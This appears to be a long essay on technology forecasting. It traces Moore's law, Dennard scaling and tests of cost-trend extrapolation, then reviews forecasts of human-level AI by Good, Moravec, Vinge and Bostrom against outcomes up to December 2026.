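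Forecasters were most confident about the end of work. Gordon and Helmer thought that only the ablest people might be needed to run an automated economy, that most others might become "economically useless", and that earning a living could become a privilege rather than a necessity. A third of their automation panel thought automation would bring social upheaval. Time's *The Futurists* reported a forecast that by 2000 machines would make everyone in the United States, in effect, independently wealthy. Even families where nobody worked would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars.

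That is about $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000 dollars. The median American household had an income of about $42,000 that year, usually from work, and the number of Americans with jobs had roughly doubled since 1964. Businesses adopted computers on a huge scale, as the forecasters expected, but the computers of 2000 could do only part of most jobs, and employers found other work for people to do.

Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission behind the Daedalus issue, was more cautious. He wrote that the United States of 2000 would, in its gadgets, be more like that of 1967 than different, because the car, the aeroplane, the telephone and television had already set the pattern of daily life. He expected a national computer network, with terminals in homes and offices for looking things up and ordering goods, but thought it would change intellectual work and organisations more than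 everyday life. That fairly described the internet's effects in 2000, but not the smartphone's later on. He was no more cautious than Kahn and Wiener about ageing, and wrote that its control "may be at hand".

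## Moore's law and the cost curves of other technologies

Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts did well largely because chips kept getting cheaper at a steady rate. Few trends of the period lasted as long. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, first published this one as a line through five data points in the trade magazine *Electronics* in April 1965.

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, mainly transistors, which act as tiny switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore plotted the number of components per chip on a logarithmic scale but did not name the chips. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, later worked out what they probably were, and EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes them. All five devices came from Fairchild, and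 the first was a single transistor.

| Year | Device | Components | Doublings since 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Transistor | 1 | 0 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 2.8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 5.9 |

The number of components on a chip had doubled about once a year, to about 64. Moore forecast ten more doublings, to 65,000 components by 1975. Henry Adams had also extended six doublings by ten more, and his forecast failed. Moore's forecast had better support because he knew why the number was rising and had checked that engineers could build such a chip.

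### Why the cheapest chip kept growing

Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, which had about 50 in 1965, rather than on the largest chip anyone could make.

A simple model shows why there is a cheapest size. Suppose that making a chip costs C whatever is on it, that one component in every n₀ is faulty on average, and that a single fault ruins the chip. A chip with n components then works with a probability of about e^(−n/n₀), so the cost per component on a working chip is

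(C/n) · e^(n/n₀)

When n, the number of components on a chip, is small, adding components spreads the fixed cost over more of them, but when n is large, most chips fail and the maker has to throw them away. The cost per component is lowest at n = n₀. If n₀ is 50, a chip with 200 components costs five times as much per component as one with 50.

The number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component rises as manufacturers improve. If they halve the fault rate, that number doubles and each component costs half as much. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

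Moore also checked whether 65,000 components would fit. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the time were an inch or more across. He saw no basic obstacle to making nearly every chip work, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed". His forecast needed only better use of existing methods, unlike Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed, which needed an unknown discovery.

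Moore's forecast was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten, so chips reached about half the number of components he had forecast. In a talk published as *Keynote Transcript* (2003), Moore recalled that he had never expected the forecast to be precise and had mainly wanted to persuade people that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

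### The revision of 1975

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into three causes:

- Chips had become about 20 times larger.
- Finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area.
- Better design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100, mostly by wasting less space between components.

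The third cause had contributed the most and was running out. Components already covered nearly the whole surface of the newest memory chips, so Moore thought better packing could increase the number of components by a factor of four at most. The other two causes had multiplied the number by 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

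Moore was right about the new, slower rate but wrong about when it would start. He had seen a promising kind of memory chip in the laboratory and thought it would keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years. The chip made too many random errors, and the slowdown came at once. Still, he had found the reason for a slowdown while the curve was close to its old path.

People often quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore said in 2003 that he had never given that figure. It came from an Intel colleague who was estimating processor performance, which grew faster than the number of components.

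### Smaller, faster and no hotter

Shrinking transistors saves space, and for about thirty years it also made chips faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the argument. The argument assumes that engineers divide every length on the chip, and the voltage, by the same factor k, which in practice was about 1.4 per generation.

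1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, or half, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Each one switches k times as fast, or 40% faster.
3. The energy for one switch depends on the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds at a given voltage) and on the square of the voltage. The capacitance falls to 1/k and the voltage squared to 1/k², so the energy falls to 1/k³, or a little over a third.
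4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. It falls to k/k³, or 1/k², for each transistor, exactly as much as the area does.

Power per square millimetre therefore stays the same. Each generation of chips could do 2.8 times as much computing for the same electricity.

This is *Dennard scaling*, and it ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A switched-off transistor blocks the current with an energy barrier, and a lower voltage requires a lower barrier. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross anyway, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the barrier drops. Transistors started with a barrier of about 0.8 volts, so for years the leakage was too small to matter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds that the insulating layer inside the transistor also limited scaling,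 because it leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 1/k. A chip with twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, then uses twice as much power. Processors were already close to 130 watts, about the most heat that a fan and heat sink can remove, so designers stopped raising clock speeds. Instead, they put several slower processors on each chip, which helps only with work that software can divide up.

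Some of the earlier gain in speed had also been a one-time effect. Designers had raised the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes per second, by dividing the work into smaller steps, which they could not do indefinitely. According to the National Research Council, a step took as much time as 60 to 90 basic switching operations in the late 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004.

In February 2003 Moore looked at Intel's figures for processor performance and saw "no sign of decelerating", though the slowdown was only a year or two away. He did anticipate its cause. In the same talk he warned about leakage, guessed that the voltage could not go much below one volt, and said "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop".

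### Components, clock speed and price in 2026

The trends that people call Moore's law have separated since then, and a forecast based on one of them can fail while another continues.

The number of components on a chip is still growing, though somewhat more slowly than Moore's rule of doubling every two years. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in its predecessor, Blackwell, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*. But Rubin is two pieces of silicon joined together, each about as large as manufacturers can make, as HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* explains. Each piece has about 168 billion transistors, up from about 33,000 components on a chip in 1975. That is 22 doublings in 51 years, or one every 2.3 years.

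Moore's original measure was the number of components at the lowest cost, and Rubin is not built to be cheap. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was reported in June to be raising prices on all its advanced processes by 5% to 10% (Uko, 2026, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'*). Fitting more transistors on each wafer can still outweigh a rise of that size, but for most of the industry's history those gains had smaller price increases to offset.

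Engineers expect to keep shrinking transistors. The Belgian research centre imec published a roadmap in June that runs to 2038. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that it emphasises the size of groups of transistors more than the size of individual ones.

Clock speeds have hardly risen in twenty years. Between 1990 and 2004 they doubled about every two years, from 33 million steps per second (33 MHz) in a fast desktop processor to 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in the fastest. At that pace processors would now run at nearly 8,000 GHz, but the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 GHz, in short bursts.

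**Price-performance**, the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys, is still growing quickly for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. This ratio rose by 49% a year (with a margin of error from 36% to 66%) between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The figures use the peak performance on the specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach.

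Much of this gain comes from design. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026), Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell but five times the peak speed at running AI models, because Nvidia specialised the chip further for that work. Better software adds to the gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better chips, better algorithms and competition between sellers have cut the price of reaching a given score on AI tests five- to tenfold a year, much faster than the price of computation has fallen.

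Memory prices, by contrast, rose in 2026. AI data centres bought so much DRAM, the working memory of computers, that the contract price of a standard chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending this year. Epoch's series stops just before most of this increase, so the price-performance of complete AI systems has probably improved more slowly in 2026 than the series' trend.

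### Why the trend lasted

One reason is that transistors had a lot of room to shrink. In 1965 neighbouring transistors were about 50 micrometres apart, the width of some 200,000 silicon atoms. Shrinking that distance to a single atom would double the number of transistors per square inch about 35 times. On Rubin, transistors are on average about 70 nanometres apart, or 300 atoms, so engineers have used a little over half of those doublings. They cannot use all the rest, because a working transistor needs many atoms.

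Moore repeatedly expected the trend to end sooner than it did, a mistake Platt had also made about computers. He said in 2003 that he had once expected the lines on chips to get no finer than one micrometre, and later a quarter of a micrometre, because light cannot easily print anything smaller than its own wavelength. By 2003 engineers were printing lines a quarter of a wavelength wide.

Customers also paid for each step. By Moore's estimate, the average price of a transistor fell over 35 years from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar, while the number sold each year rose 300-million-fold. Each time the price halved, the number sold rose about 2.4-fold, so revenue grew and could fund the next factory, whereas supersonic flight had no such market.

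At the start, the industry had to create demand for its chips. Designers distrusted ready-made circuits, so Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild, priced chips below the cost of the separate parts and below what Fairchild then spent to make them.

The forecast also became a target. Chipmakers, their suppliers, universities and governments drew up an industry roadmap, which Doering describes as a rolling 15-year extrapolation of hundreds of technical trends. They marked each projected value by how likely engineers were to achieve it, so that researchers could see where the trend was in danger. A company that made lenses or chemicals for chip factories could then plan for the same year as its customers. Because of this coordination, Moore's law is a poor model for trends that nobody is organised to maintain, such as population growth or the speed of travel.

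But a target cannot make up for a missing market or a physical obstacle. In 1975, partly as a joke, Moore extrapolated the growth in silicon wafer diameter on the same kind of logarithmic paper and projected a future wafer more than 56 inches across. The largest wafers in commercial use are still 12 inches across.

Keeping up with Moore's law also took more and more research. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, effort doubled about every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two.

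The smooth curve therefore does not show the steep rise in research effort behind it. Anyone who extends it to 2050 at the same rate is also assuming about five times as much research effort as now, from people or from AI. Moore told engineers in 2003 that "no exponential is forever" and that their job was to "delay forever," as eWeek reported.

### Testing extrapolation on other technologies

Moore's law is the most famous success of extrapolation, and people remember it because it succeeded. A fair test needs many technologies and a forecasting rule fixed in advance. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran such a test in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester, beer and milk.

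They treated cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + random shock

where μ is the average yearly change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The size of a typical shock is K. In this model a shock is permanent. If a bad year raises the cost, the forecast starts again from the higher level, whereas a forecaster who fits a straight line expects the cost to return to the old line.

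To forecast h years ahead from m years of past changes, one takes the average past change and multiplies it by h. Apart from a correction for very short records, the variance of the error, which is the average squared error, is

K² (h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second, h²/m, comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that recurs every year. More data reduces the second term but not the first.

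Transistors got about 40% cheaper a year. The average yearly change in the natural log of cost was μ = −0.50, with a standard deviation of K = 0.24, over m = 37 years of data. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is K²(τ + τ²/m). At 10 years the variance is 0.73, so the typical error is 0.86 on the log scale, or a factor of 2.4 in cost. At 30 years the typical error is 1.77, or a factor of 5.9. With only five years of data, the typical error of the 30-year forecast would be a factor of more than 30.

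Farmer and Lafond then checked the formula by hindcasting. They took six years of data at a time, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared 6,391 forecasts with actual outcomes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

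The table doubles the variance to allow for this. The last column divides the error in cost by the average yearly improvement to convert it into an error in the date.

| Technology | Years ahead | Central forecast, compared with today's cost | 95% range | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 10 | 1/150 | 1/14 to 1/1,600 | 5 years either way |
| Transistors | 30 | 1/3,300,000 | 1/24,000 to 1/440,000,000 | 10 years either way |
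| Solar panels | 10 | 37% | 8% to 165% | 15 years either way |
| Solar panels | 30 | 5% | 0.2% to 116% | 31 years either way |

For transistors, even the pessimistic end of the range is an enormous improvement. Solar panels improved more slowly, at about 10% a year, and the shocks were large relative to that rate. A forecaster could say that panels would probably get much cheaper, but not in which decade they would reach a given price. The 30-year rows are also less certain than they look, because Farmer and Lafond did not test forecasts beyond 20 years.

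Solar prices since then allow a rough check. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the method's central forecast for 2024 is about $0.37, with a 95% range from about $0.08 to $1.67. By the end of 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around $0.10, just inside the bottom of the range.

Experts with detailed models did worse. Rupert Way and colleagues, in "Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition" (2022), collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

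The method did much worse during the memory shortage. DRAM is one of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, where its price fell by about 36% a year. The price rise between October 2025 and September 2026 was four to six times the typical error for a forecast of that length, which is practically impossible under the model. Prices fell again after the previous shortage peaked in 2018, so the long decline may resume. But the model describes ordinary variation in technical progress, and memory prices also depend on demand.

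### Cost and cumulative production

*Wright's law*, which is older than Moore's law, links cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Lang's learning rates for nuclear power are an application of this law.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart. If each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20%, and total production doubles every five years, then cost falls by 20% every five years, which is the exponential decline over time that Moore's law describes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested both rules on 51 products and found that they performed about equally well, because production of most of the products had grown at a fairly steady rate. The test gave Wright's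 law a slight advantage, since it assumed that forecasters already knew future production.

Whether costs fall with experience or with time matters when production speeds up or slows down. If experience causes the fall, it stops when people stop buying, and governments can speed it up by subsidising early sales, whereas such subsidies waste money if costs fall with time whatever people do. The evidence is mixed. Causation can also run the other way, since a lower price leads people to buy more, and Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others that found steady declines in cost even where experience had not grown exponentially. The cost of nuclear power has risen, which fits neither rule.

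### The technologies that are missing

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, about a fifth of the total. These included petrol, crude oil, maize, sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Farmer and Lafond were open about this choice, which they made because they wanted to study improving technologies. But they based it on each technology's full record, and a forecaster partway through that record could not have known how it would end. In 1965, for example, nuclear power would have looked like an improving technology.

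Even among the 53 technologies, most improved much more slowly than computer chips. The typical one got about 7% cheaper a year, which halves the cost in ten years. Only five improved by more than 12% a year: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. All but DNA sequencing are electronics. Someone in 1965 who picked a technology at random and expected it to follow Moore's law would nearly always have been wrong.

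The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond's main criterion was that cost data existed, and people seldom keep twenty years of cost records for a product that failed. Passenger rockets have no such series, and fusion power has never had a selling price. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. The book's data stop a year before the oil embargo, which raised the cost of making many of those chemicals.

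Because of these gaps, the measured errors understate the uncertainty in forecasts for a new technology that may not succeed at all. The gaps matter less for technologies that have already been getting cheaper for decades. For those, there is good evidence that extending the trend gives a useful forecast of cost, and the size of past errors shows how far to trust it.

### From cheap components to changed lives

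In 1965 Moore also predicted that chips would lead to home computers, portable telephones and automatic controls for cars, and wrote that an electronic wristwatch lacked only a display. All of them arrived. He could foresee them because engineers already knew how to make a computer, a telephone or a clock from electronic parts, and the only obstacles were price and size. Nobody knew how to design a machine that could do any human job, so nobody could predict when one would arrive from the falling price per component.

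A large fall in cost can also have little effect on what people pay. Solar panels became about 2,300 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, by Farmer and Lafond's figures, one of the largest declines on record outside electronics. American households still pay about as much for a unit of electricity, after inflation, as they did in 1970. Most of their electricity comes from other sources, and even solar power needs land, installation and wires, whose costs have not fallen as much.

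## From faster computers to machines as intelligent as people

Several twentieth-century researchers thought they could predict when machines would become as intelligent as people, even though nobody knew how to build such a machine. The brain proves that an object weighing about 1.5 kilograms can have human intelligence. Given an estimate of how much computation a brain does, they could use the trend in computing costs to predict the year a machine would do as much. They needed a separate argument to get from a powerful enough computer to one that thinks, and they had the least evidence for this step.

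### An ultraintelligent machine before 2000

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, made the best-known early forecast without extrapolating a curve. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

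Good believed that designers of an intelligent machine would first have to understand the brain better, and he devoted much of his paper to a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to do many things in parallel, which describes the AI of 2026 quite well. But these ideas about its design gave him little reason to expect it by 2000 rather than 2050.

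### How much computing is a brain worth?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the estimate that most later forecasters used. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, because biologists understand it unusually well and engineers had written programs that do a similar job. He measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

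1. The retina reports edges and movements in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
4. If the rest of the brain does as much work per cubic centimetre, the whole brain is worth 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

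Scaling by volume is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. The dimensions he gives for the retina, less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, imply only that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. The ratio is 75,000 by weight, in a version of the estimate that the Foresight Institute quotes. By number of neurons it is 1,000, based on Moravec's figures of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Matching the brain would then take only 10¹² instructions a second.

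In 1998 an AI researcher's own computer ran at about 500 MIPS. A computer running at 100 million MIPS would be 200,000 times as fast, which takes 17.6 doublings. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The table shows when computers would match the brain at each of these rates, for three estimates of the brain's computing power.

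| Instructions per second to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2022 | 2034 | 2046 |

Moravec expected a $1,000 machine with the power of a brain in the 2020s, near the middle of the table. Each row down multiplies the estimate of the brain's computing power by 100, which is about seven doublings. A hundredfold error therefore moves the date by 7 years if computers double in power every year, and by 13 if they double every two years. When growth is this fast, an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100 can still narrow the date to a decade or two.

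The doubling time matters more. If the brain estimate stays at 10¹⁴, lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 24 months delays the date by 17 years. The table gives dates only for hardware.

### The check against chess

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

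This was a weak test, because Moravec had no independent measure of how much of the brain chess uses and so could have called almost any ratio plausible. The amount of computation a task needs also depends heavily on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires playing at about Kasparov's level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. By Moravec's arithmetic, that rate requires about 320 MIPS, which would mean Kasparov was using 1/300,000 of his brain.

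### Dates that moved

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) gives a candid account of his earlier forecasts. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed about 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to match it in about 20 years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he raised his estimate to 10¹³ operations a second and forecast that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by 2020 or 2030.

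In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power another tenfold and cut the assumed price of a machine that could match it to a tenth. His forecast now required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, but the predicted date stayed at about 2030 because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

The early dates depended on someone paying for the machine, and nobody did. But by December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, more than Moravec's original figure for a brain, and no intelligent machine appeared. Moravec argued that AI researchers couldn't use such computers. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but as AI budgets shrank, researchers moved from million-dollar machines to $10,000 workstations and stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. After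 1990 their computers improved, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought instead that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the most famous forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on steady progress in hardware, and allowed for several routes, including computer networks and close links between people and machines. He separately claimed that the human era would end shortly after such intelligence arrived.

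Vinge acknowledged how little anyone knew about the brain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. That is 33 doublings, so at one to two years per doubling, an error of this size would have moved the date by 33 to 66 years.

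He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated chips. He compared the result to the end of progress that Gunther Stent had predicted. Clock speeds did level off, but the cause was heat, and the number of components on a chip kept growing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated hardware and software separately. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate of the brain and worked out a higher one from its parts:

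10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, but the rounding moves the date by only a year or two. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of 1997, Bostrom calculated that a machine would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He was more cautious than most other forecasters and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

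For the software, Bostrom expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's basic principles by about 2012, an estimate he called "a wild guess". He doubted that researchers could rely on backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well.

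Bostrom's paper outlined "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033. In 2008 he added a note explaining that he had not meant to deny that a case could also be made against it, and that he gave superhuman AI by that date less than a 50% chance.

### Software, understanding and fear

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality", attacked this reasoning in "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000). He argued that software did not improve the way hardware did. As chips got faster, programs got bigger and slower and used up the gain, and large programs still broke when someone made a small change. A computer as powerful as a brain would be no use if nobody could write the program for it.

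People who used personal computers in 2000 could see his point, but it applies to programs that people write line by line. Moravec had already noticed that the best programs for reading handwriting and recognising speech learned from examples instead, and that faster computers gave learning an advantage over hand-coding. He expected large computers "at the factory" to do the training, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the robots that would run the finished copies. AI companies now work in much the same way.

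Other critics said that processing power is not the same as understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person gives sensible written answers without understanding them, and Searle argued that computers also follow rules without understanding. He may be right about understanding, but the person still gives the right answers, so his argument is no objection to a forecast of what machines will be able to do. The physicist Roger Penrose made a testable claim, that human mathematicians have insights no computer program can match, but AI's proofs in 2026 make it hard to defend.

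Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, expected the trend to continue and feared the result. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), he wrote that he had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, until research on molecular electronics changed his mind. He now thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as they were in 2000, enough to build the robots Moravec described. Joy shared some of Lanier's doubts. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, so he did not trust engineers to control machines that could copy themselves. He asked scientists to give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

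Scientists did not give it up. Joy's hardware forecast is roughly on course. A $2,000 graphics card of 2025 does very roughly 100,000 times as many calculations a second as a personal computer of 2000, though molecular electronics did not contribute to the increase.

### Exponential computing and linear ability

Even if hardware improves exponentially, the abilities it produces may grow much more slowly. The philosopher David Thorstad argued this in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), pointing out that decades of exponential growth in computing had brought only roughly linear gains on many tasks.

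Chess allows a test, because players have numerical ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Moravec estimated that between the first chess programs and Deep Blue, the number of move sequences a machine could explore rose ten-million-fold, or 23 doublings. If the first programs played at a beginner's rating of 800 and Deep Blue at 2,800, each doubling added about 86 points, enough to score 62% against the previous version. This is linear growth from exponential input, as Thorstad says. Even this calculation overstates the contribution of hardware, because some of the gain came from better programs.

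But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a gain of 2,000 points multiplies them by 100,000. Progress that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in odds. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that general AI ability has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same improvement. If so, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the choice of measure.

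Linear growth was also fast enough to take chess computers from beginner to world champion, a gap of only about 2,000 rating points, in forty years. In December 1996 Sullivan pointed out that the world's chess champion was still human. Five months later Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Thorstad's argument is therefore weak against a forecast that machines will reach the human level by some date, but much stronger against Good's intelligence explosion. If every further step in ability takes ten times as much computing, a machine that designs a slightly better machine will not set off a runaway process unless computing power or algorithms also improve faster and faster.

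### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Wrong |
| Bostrom: supercomputer at 10¹⁴ operations a second, 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: supercomputer at 10¹⁷, 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec: about 10¹⁴ for $1,000, in the 2020s | Between 2018 and 2025 |
| Bostrom: the brain's basic principles known by about 2012 | Wrong |
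| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence, 2005–2030 | In some fields, and open for the rest |
| Vinge: end of the human era shortly afterwards | Not so far |
| Moravec: machines match people at everything by about 2050 | Open |

The hardware forecasts were very accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. The date when a cheap computer reached 10¹⁴ depends on what counts as an operation. A graphics card that cost between $1,000 and $1,200 in 2018 reached that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Reaching it in more precise arithmetic took until 2025, with a card that cost $2,000.

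Neither supercomputer became intelligent when it passed the threshold. In an October 2005 update to his paper, Bostrom noted that computers had overtaken Moravec's estimate and that AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. Vinge had expected something like this. He thought developing the software would involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

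AI has most clearly surpassed individual people in mathematics. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which approximations computers can find efficiently. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

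The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). That is a very large increase in 13 months, but the model's work was still worse than the professional's on more than half of the projects.

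Robots are further behind. "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot did one kind of job, picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96% success. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general language models controlled a simulated humanoid, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

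Moravec had predicted roughly this order. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did master theorem proving before physical work. He was less accurate about social interaction, since machines learned to hold a fluent conversation years before they could reliably handle household objects.

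AI also still fails at things people find easy. Google researchers wrote 544 easy questions for "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, they averaged 86%. Most of the errors came from misreading images.

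### Chips, money and algorithms

Vinge may yet prove right about 2030. It is less clear that he will have been right for the reason he gave.

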